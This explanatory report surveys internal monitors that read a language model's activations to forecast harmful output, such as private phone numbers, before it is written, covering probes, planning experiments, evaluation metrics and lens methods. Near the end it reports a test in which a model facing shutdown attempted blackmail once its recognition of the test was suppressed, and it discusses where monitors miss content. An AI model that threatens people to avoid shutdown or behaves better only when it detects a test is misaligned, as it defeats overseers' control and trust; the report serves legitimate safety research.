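# Monitoring a language model's planned content before its output is generated

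## What does it mean to catch content before it is written?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chatbots want to keep some text from users, such as weapons instructions or other people's private details. They mostly rely on filters, which are separate programs that read text and block whatever breaks a policy. A newer safeguard, the internal monitor, reads the numbers the model computes while it generates text. These numbers can contain planned content, meaning information about words the model has not yet produced. The goal is to detect harmful planned content and raise an alarm before the model writes it.

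Discussions of catching content before it is written tend to conflate three claims: that a signal inside the model predicts later text, that the model uses the signal to produce that text, and that acting on the signal prevents harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a monitor can predict later text even when nobody has tested the other two claims.

A user asks an assistant how to contact a woman in a news story, and the assistant has so far written "You can reach her at". Those five words contain nothing private, but the next few might give her employer's switchboard number or her own mobile number.

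Chatbots do sometimes give out private phone numbers. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes how Novak asked five chatbots for his own number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, but ChatGPT gave a real number that he had given up a few years before, apparently taken from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he made in 2016. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no deja de recomendar* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that chatbots, mostly Google's Gemini Flash, gave out a Spanish engineer's private number as the contact for an online pharmacy and other businesses. He received at least eight messages or calls between August and October. The answer would have been a good one if the number had belonged to the pharmacy, but a rule that detects phone numbers by their format can't distinguish between the two cases.

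### One generation step

Each step begins with the prefix, which is the prompt together with everything the model has written so far. The model turns every token of the prefix into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at each position, mixing in information from the positions before it. The vector at one layer for one token position is an activation, also known as a hidden state. (Software normally stores the results for earlier positions, so a new step only has to compute the newest one.)

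The model uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a made-up example, after "You can reach her at", "the" might get 0.40, "her" 0.25, and tokens that begin a phone number 0.15 combined, with the rest spread over thousands of others. A selection rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "the". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a phone number would begin immediately in about 15 out of 100 runs. The chosen token joins the prefix, the surrounding software shows it to the user or holds it back, and the next step begins.

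A model computes its activations before it samples the next token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab, 2026) notes that the activations its internal monitor reads depend only on the current prefix. Two runs that diverge after "at" therefore have identical activations up to that point, so no monitor can tell from them which token will be sampled. At best, it can report the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the prefix determines the whole continuation, so a monitor has a definite outcome to predict, but a small classifier may not be able to extract it from the activations.

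### Where each control acts

A prompt check runs before the first step, so it can use only the user's request. That gives it little to work with when a request, such as "How can I contact her?", has both good and bad answers. Also reading the response helps some filters much more than others. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers reword to get round safeguards. With one small guard, attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time when the guard read only the prompt and 30.3% when it read the prompt and the finished response. With another guard of the same size, the rates were 24.6% and 22.1%.

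An internal monitor runs during a generation step, once the layers it reads have computed their activations, so it can produce a score before the selection rule picks the next token. Its main component is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations.

A decoding constraint acts next, after the model computes the token probabilities and before the selection rule picks a token. It might set the probability of every digit to zero after "at", so the selection rule has to pick from the remaining tokens. The assistant then can't write "555", but it can still write "five five five" unless the constraint covers that too. Constrained beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel, is one example of this method.

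A streaming filter checks tokens the model has already chosen, while the text is still incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, the filter receives the user's request, the earlier tokens and the newest token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). One classifier can serve as both a prompt filter and a streaming filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier first assesses the prompt alone and then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model samples them.

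The last check is a filter on the finished text. It can examine the whole answer, including any later sentence that changes the meaning of an earlier one, but by then the model has already written any content that monitoring was meant to prevent.

### Displayed or generated

Catching content before the user sees it is different from catching it before the model writes it, though descriptions of internal monitors often conflate the two. Catching it before the user sees it requires no insight into the model, because any filter can do it if the software withholds text until the filter has finished. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe the operator's choice, which is to hold the response back and make users wait, or to show it early and accept an "exposure window" in which unsafe text may already be on the screen.

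*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a strict form of withholding, in which a filter must allow or block each chunk of text before it reaches the user, because a released chunk can't be recalled. If a rule matches complete phone numbers and a number arrives as "555-0" and then "134", the filter withholds the second chunk, which completes the pattern, but the user already has the first. The filter also doesn't predict what comes next. In one example, a policy matches the whole words "color" and "shape", and the filter blocks as soon as "shape" arrives, even though one more letter would have made it "shapes", which the policy doesn't match.

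Catching content before the model generates it requires a forecast. Kavumba and colleagues define the quantity to forecast, the future risk of a prefix, as the expected harmfulness of the completed response:

$$V^{*}(x, y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q}\left[\mathcal{O}(x, y_{\leq t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\leq t}$ the response so far, $\tilde{y}$ a possible continuation from a distribution $q$, and $\mathcal{O}$ a judge that scores the completed text from 0 to 1. They can't average over every continuation, so they sample some and average the scores. Their main setup draws four continuations from each of four models. If the judge scored four of the sixteen completions of "You can reach her at" as 1 and the other twelve as 0, the prefix's estimated risk would be 0.25.

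They then train a separate guard model, StreamGuard, to predict this number from the text of the prefix. So a forecast doesn't have to come from the model's activations. A monitor that reads activations also doesn't necessarily forecast. The safety score in *SingProbe Technical Report* comes from activations but measures the risk of the response generated up to the current token.

A model's activations are computed from the prefix, so a monitor that reads only the text has the same information in principle, but it can't see how the model processes that text. StreamGuard was trained on continuations from a fixed pool of Llama and Qwen models, so its score estimates where such models tend to go from a given prefix. The model being monitored may have different tendencies. A probe on its activations might detect them, but this needs to be tested. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation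 via Internal Activations* (2026), which studies models that exploit flaws in how they are scored, says a central advantage of activation monitoring is that it works before text becomes visible to the user. This is a real advantage over a judge that needs the completed response, but a much smaller one over a streaming filter with a short buffer, unless the activations also predict what comes next.

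Forecasting harmful content before it appears can block harmless text. Kavumba and colleagues give the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which a forecaster should score high even though it contains no instructions yet. But Wang and colleagues note that a filter that stops at "overdose" in "how to overdose" may have cut off a passage about preventing overdoses. Likewise, an alarm at "You can reach her at" would suppress a switchboard number as well as a private one.

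### Three senses of "planned"

In the weakest sense, a model has planned whatever its next-token probabilities favour. The 0.15 probability it assigns to digits after "at" is a plan in this sense. Such a plan covers only the next token, and the model computes one at every step, whether or not anything interesting follows.

A second sense covers information in the activations that predicts later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) frames this as how much the computation on a prefix reveals about tokens several steps later. If a probe reading the activations at "You can" could predict that a phone number was coming, the number would be planned in this sense. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think this use of "planned" is too broad. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model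 does no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. In the phone example, the user's question already makes a number likely, so a successful probe may have detected only the topic.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two causal conditions. First, a representation of a later word must form more than one token before that word and cause the model to write it. Second, the representation must cause the model to write preceding text that fits the word. In their example, "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. A model that chooses "an" because of an internal representation of "accountant" meets both conditions. "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably doesn't qualify, because although an early representation of "Austin" may well cause the final word, the model would have written "is" anyway.

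Other work uses similar criteria. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that an internal feature both encode a future token and influence the tokens leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely compatible with planning from a site in the network that causally shapes the output. How often models meet these criteria is a separate question.

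An alarm only needs a signal that predicts what the model will write. A probe that reliably fires before the model writes a private phone number is useful even if the signal it reads has no effect on the output. Steering, which means changing activations to change the text, needs a signal that does affect the output, because editing any other signal won't remove the phone number. Since this report is about monitoring, it uses "planned content" to mean information that predicts later text, whether or not that information also helps cause it.

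The three senses describe probabilities, what a classifier can predict, and what happens when an experimenter changes some numbers. None of them implies a conscious intention or refers to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which Hanna and Ameisen treat separately as explicit, verbalised planning. Written reasoning is text that an ordinary filter can scan, and it is a separate source of evidence. A model might write that it will give the office number and then give the private one, and activations can predict a number when the model has written no reasoning.

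### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 responses, of which 100 disclose a private number. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses a private number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm, here 99 of 9,900 (1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 179 (about 45%). Precision depends on how common the harm is. If only 10 responses in 10,000 disclosed a number, the same monitor would raise 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and its precision would be about 7%.

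A monitor outputs a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

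Papers often report AUROC, which can hide the failure an operator cares about. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. In the table above, a rate of 15.12% would raise the number of false alarms from 99 to about 1,500.

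Recall should be treated with the same suspicion, because it depends on which harmful cases the evaluators chose to count. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds so that each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, then tested the monitors on indirectly worded harmful requests. Three monitors that read activations on the prompt had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.92. They caught 66% to 71% of the requests that the model refused anyway, and 21% to 24% of those it answered.

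Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These are shares of all traffic, including harmful exchanges, because real conversations aren't labeled. They approximate false positive rates only if harmful requests are rare.

The table also doesn't show when each alarm occurs. An alarm at "You can" and an alarm on the last digit both count as hits, though only the first could keep the number from being written. Neither recall nor AUROC measures this lead time, the number of tokens between an alarm and the onset of the harmful content.

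## Does a model represent later words before it writes them?

An alarm can give advance warning only if the activations at one token carry information about text several tokens later. They may not, because developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, and a model could do that well while working out each word only when it is about to write it. But later positions use the activations of earlier ones, so training can also reward computation that helps the model predict words further on.

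### From the next token to the one after

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover upcoming text from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" must favour "New", because the model picks that token next. They tested whether the same vector also contained information about "York".

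Their simplest methods were linear maps from the vector to a later token. Their best method used the model itself as a decoder. They copied the vector into a second run of GPT-J, at the last position of an unrelated prompt, and looked at what the model predicted from there. Instead of words, the prompt used ten artificial vectors trained to bring out as much information as possible. At some middle layers, this method got the later token right more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it.

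The task would be harder in monitoring than in Pal and colleagues' tests, which covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the following token correctly and so left out much of the least predictable text. Their decoder also received the intervening tokens, so to predict "York" it had "New" as well as the vector from "in". The linear maps had only the vector, and they did clearly worse. Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where that confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Much of what the method detects is probably names and stock phrases that the model is about to start writing.

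In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two reasons why a vector can carry information about a later token, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model does extra work now because the result will help later. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what it needs for the next token, and those features also happen to help later. A myopic model, trained so that every computation serves only the next token, can't pre-cache. If an ordinary model does little better than a myopic one, it probably isn't pre-caching much. Wu and colleagues found that a model learns to pre-cache on synthetic data. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained their results better, though pre-caching mattered more as models grew.

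An alarm can work without pre-caching, in which a model computes information early because later words will need it. If a model has to represent "contact details" to choose the word "reach", a probe may be able to use that representation to predict that a phone number is coming, even if the model computed it only to choose "reach".

### The rabbit couplet

Rhyme is a cleaner test than ordinary prose because the experimenter knows where the rhyming word will fall, and the words just before it don't determine what it will be. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known rhyme experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

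Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined its activations with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses part of a model's computation as a long list of features. Most features are zero on any given input, and each tends to respond to a single concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", another word that fits the rhyme.

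They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a direction for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits, the model could end the line with "green". The change in the middle of the line matters more than the change at its end, because it shows that the planned word had influenced the words before it. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, while "a powerful" leads up to something abstract.

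The result is persuasive, but it comes from a few examples in one closed model. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

A monitor rarely cares about one exact word. It cares about properties of the answer, such as whether the answer will contain a private number. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether probes could predict such properties before the model had written anything. They stored the activations at the end of the prompt, let the model answer by greedy decoding, and trained small neural networks to predict six things:

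- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which of four animals would turn up in a story
- which option the model would pick after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct (they call this "answer confidence")
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

Across four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions, the probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks. The probes' predictions of length and step count correlated with the real values, strongly in the chat models. Probes trained on one dataset kept some of their accuracy on another, for example when tested on a different collection of maths problems. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, or to name the animal they would choose. The chat models did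 only slightly better than chance, the base models were near chance or below it, and both did much worse than the probes.

Neither comparison shows that the activations contain more information about the response than a reader could infer from the prompt. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, a hard maths problem tends to need more steps, and a story that opens in a forest is more likely to mention a fox than a fish. A classifier trained only on the prompt's text could learn all of these patterns, and it would be a much stronger baseline than random guessing. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule out this explanation, because hard problems need more steps in both.

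They did guard against one shortcut. If a model may answer "yes" or "oui", a probe can predict which by detecting the language of the next word. So they wrote prompts that kept the property out of the first token, for instance by asking for an explanation before the answer. This removes clues from the next token, but the probe could still use clues in the question. They left it to later work to test whether the predicted information influences the answer.

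Hanna and Ameisen examined that question for the animal stories. On Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, their probes reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If the information the probe found there determined the animal, the animal in the story should have switched. They cite the experiment as evidence against equating a successful probe with planning.

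### Testing for a causal role

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues set out a two-part test for whether a feature belongs to a plan. The first part tests whether the feature encodes the later word. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and researchers can convert that direction into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The feature passes this part if the later word is among the top-scoring tokens.

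For the second part, the experimenters subtract that direction from the activations at an earlier position and let the model continue. The edit must change the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and it must remove the later word from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later word only at the step just before the model writes it. They exclude cases where the word already appears in the prompt. They also exclude edits that produce nonsense, because a word's disappearance from broken output is weak evidence of planning.

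Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, failed this test on the carrot couplet. It finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no group of features met both conditions. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. On short programming tasks, the same model switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

One task asked for code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. The model needed a comma to introduce the sorting rule, and the "1" came eight tokens after the comma. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model predicted the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the unit test.

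Another of their cases is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, and it wrote a formula containing (n+2). The earliest feature they credit with planning the "2" is in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, about 160 tokens before the formula. A first-layer feature can hardly be the result of working out a formula. Suppressing the feature did push the model towards a different, wrong program, but the feature may carry some aspect of the task's wording that the model needs later, which isn't a plan in any meaningful sense.

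Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in how five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose between "a" and "an". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the coming noun required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". They found features in the models for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely in cases a model had been getting right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases a model had been getting wrong, while boosting random features didn't help. These changes hardly affected "a", the models' default, so the features seem to matter mainly when the model needs to write "an" instead.

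In a parallel test with "is" and "are", the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Their failures therefore weren't due to an inability to work out what was coming.

Experiments on question answering give similar results. Maar and colleagues edited activations at the end of a question to favour a different noun, such as "heart" instead of "eye". In all 23 open models they tested, the edit also shifted the choice of article before the noun.

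### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A probe and an intervention can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activation. The clearest example is *Where's the Plan?*, in which Ma and Rui applied both methods to rhyming couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

In the probing experiment, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model write its own. They then trained linear probes, each a single layer of weights that turns an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probes had to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at positions inside the second line, even though those positions are closer to the rhyme. The accuracy advantage over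 probes at the first word of the second line grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Ma and Rui ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They saved the activation at one position in the "fear" run and put it in the same place in the "fright" run, leaving the words of the prompt unchanged. Then they let the model write the second line. If that line rhymes with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the replaced activation affected the rhyme. They used five such pairs and drew twenty completions for each.

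The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time, the effect of patching shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and the line break's effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another. As a check, they patched the last word with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather, which almost never produced the other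 rhyme.

The other models always took the rhyme from the rhyme word itself. The probe could still read rhyme information at the line break, perhaps because that position attends to the word before it and picks up its sound, but the models did not use this information.

Maar and colleagues' measurements mostly agree with Ma and Rui's, although Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, did the same for another family, and added the difference, multiplied by 1.5, at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered the rhyme in all 23 models, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

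The disagreement is over what counts as a plan. Editing the activation at "wing" to resemble the activation at "night" may amount to changing the word that the next line has to rhyme with. A model that chose its rhyme only on reaching the last word would then switch rhymes too. The edit shows planning only if the words before the rhyme also change to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues found examples of this. Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word from finished couplets and had the model fill in the final word. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were leading up to the rhyme.

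Hanna and Ameisen ran a related test on Qwen-3 and found little evidence of planning. In the larger models, steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time and altered some of the words before it, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The model seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second. They kept the first line in view during this test, which may have masked a weak effect from the rest of the line, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to claim that models in general choose the words of a line to lead to its rhyme.

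### How far ahead the information reaches

In ordinary text, probes can predict exact words only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, to predict the token one, two or more places ahead. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. Their couplet probes worked over about the same distance, so how far ahead probes can predict depends on the kind of text.

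Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues compared horizons across tasks in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small models of their own, compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between codes:

$$I(A; B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is the code for the computation on the prefix, and $B$ is the code for the final-layer activation from which the model chooses some later token. $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$ (its entropy), and $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. The quantity is zero if $A$ and $B$ are independent, and it grows as they carry more information about each other. Since it also depends on how the compression works, the paper compares values only within a task.

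The information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens when the models wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, but it stayed high when they had to find a path through a graph. On short paths, the prefix contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as if the models had worked backwards from the goal.

The graph task also had two correct routes. The prefix held information about the correct route the model didn't take. On short paths, it held roughly 6 to 8 times as much information about that route as about a wrong route included as a decoy. A monitor might therefore detect content that the model could have written but never writes.

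How far ahead a model represents its output may also change within a single response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to list 60 random guesses of people's heights. They collected 69 lists from each model and used regression to predict later numbers from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other.

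Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with human writing. They suggest that a person's prompt leaves the model uncertain what kind of answer fits, so its early plan is unreliable, but the plan settles as the model's own text fills the context. A simpler explanation is that a long list of numbers may fall into a repeating pattern under greedy decoding, in which case the earlier numbers would predict the later ones without any plan. The statistics also call for caution because the regression at each position used thousands of activation values to fit 69 lists. Yan and colleagues say that free text may behave differently.

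Dong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probes for the story's animal and for the correctness of an answer did well at the start of a response, worse in the middle, and better again towards the end. The studies had different targets, which may partly explain the different results. A broad property can be fairly predictable from the prompt even when the number or word eight tokens away is not, and "this answer will disclose a private number" is closer to a broad property. However, all of these experiments used harmless targets, so they don't show how far ahead harmful text could be predicted.

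### What a monitor can assume

A probe that predicts a later word can be enough to raise an alarm, but an operator who wants to change that word needs a causal test to find where to edit. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the line break predicts the rhyme word much better than probes later in the line, yet patching the activation there would almost always leave the rhyme unchanged. The edit has to be made at the last word of the first line. The right position also differs between models in the same family, as the two Gemma-3 models in the table show, so an operator has to repeat the test for each model.

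Detecting that a concept is present isn't enough even for an alarm. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features behind "an accountant" appear simply to represent the word and aren't specific to planning. Similarly, a feature for phone numbers could be active because the model is about to explain why it won't give one. A useful probe has to be trained on what the model went on to write after similar prefixes, including many where the subject came up but no private number followed. To justify reading activations, it should also outperform a classifier given only the same text.

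## How can planned content be read from activations?

A probe detects only the kind of content it was trained to detect, so someone has to choose that content and collect labelled examples first. A probe for private phone numbers won't detect a planned bomb recipe, or a harm that nobody thought to list. Four other methods need no harm labels. Each takes a single activation, as a probe does, and turns it into something a person can read: a ranked list of words, a list of active features, or a few paragraphs of prose. Researchers built these methods to explain what a model is doing rather than to forecast its output, so it isn't clear that any of them would be good at warning of harmful output.

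### The logit lens

At the end of each generation step, the model multiplies the last layer's vector by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies the same operation to a vector from a middle layer:

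$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model always applies before that matrix. The method needs no training. It can work because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a middle-layer vector already contains part of what the last layer will use.

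In a simplified example that ignores the rescaling, a model has a vocabulary of three words and vectors of two numbers. The assistant has written "You can reach her at", and the middle-layer activation at "at" is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| office | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| mobile | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 |

The score for "mobile" is −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. On this reading, the model is about to write "the" and seems unlikely to give a mobile number.

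The logit lens is reliable only to the extent that the middle layer and the last layer use the same coordinates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently in different layers. To address this, the paper introduces the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

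The tuned lens's training objective works well for predicting the next token but poorly for finding content further ahead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried the tuned lens on a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". From about 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens gave "red" at every layer, and "Mars" appeared only in the lower ranks. In the earliest layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from a constant term that does not depend on the activation.

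### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens to find words that a model is in a position to say, either now or later. They run a text through the model and calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last layer's vector, both at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They then average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

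$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial h_L(p, t')}{\partial h_\ell(p, t)}$$

Here $h_\ell(p, t)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ of text $p$, $L$ is the last layer, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ before applying the output matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

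Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging over texts matters because a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with that text's particular use of the word. An operator computes the matrices once per model. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens computed from as few as ten texts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

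Suppose the middle layer in the toy example stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer. $J_\ell$ then swaps them, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2). The scores become 1 for "the", 2 for "office" and 3 for "mobile", and the probability of "mobile" rises from 0.09 to 0.67 for the same activation.

The matrix averages over effects on the next token and effects a hundred tokens later, so a high rank for "mobile" doesn't show whether or when the model would write the word. The readings also depend on the layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and in the last few layers the list became a prediction of the next token.

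### Swapping a planned word

A word in the list might be one that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one word for another inside the activation. Each word has its own direction in the lens, $v_s$ for the original word and $v_t$ for the replacement. The swap is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad V = [v_s \;\; v_t], \quad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

where $c$ holds the amounts of the two directions in the activation ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$) and $\sigma$ exchanges those two amounts. Everything else in the activation stays as it was.

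They gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and at the start of the second line the lens listed "fight". The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", "coming" changed to "morning" and the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed a word before the rhyme to suit the new rhyme, which meets the stricter of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. But this example is a single couplet, and because they made the swap at every token position, it can't show where the model keeps the plan. Ma and Rui's patching of single positions could show that. The lens's readings have broader support from a set of poems. At positions where the next token was only a line break, the Jacobian lens found the expected word much more often than the logit lens did, and the tuned lens almost never found it.

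Larger swap experiments used factual questions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A wider test included swaps such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals and languages. Of its 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the swap strength was doubled. The failures were concentrated in cases where the lens had barely detected the original concept, presumably because the model was using a representation that the lens doesn't capture.

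### What the list adds and what it misses

The lens often lists words the model won't write. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list at several layers. Telling a model to ignore a concept also sometimes put that concept in the list, and merely mentioning it could work almost as well as telling the model to think about it. A system prompt that forbids giving out phone numbers might therefore make "phone" appear, and a monitor could mistake this for a plan to give one out.

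Their blackmail test has the same problem. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the list contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs over six versions of the scenario, so an alarm triggered by "leverage" would have been a false alarm in those runs. The list also contained "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So recognizing the test had stopped the model from attempting blackmail, at least sometimes.

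The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens's list. They appeared only when a question required the count. Gurnee and colleagues describe such computations as automatic and warn that the lens might miss a well-practised misaligned behaviour in the same way. It might also miss the recitation of a memorised phone number, though they didn't test that. The lens lists only single tokens, so it could show "phone" or "mobile" but not a full phone number made of several tokens.

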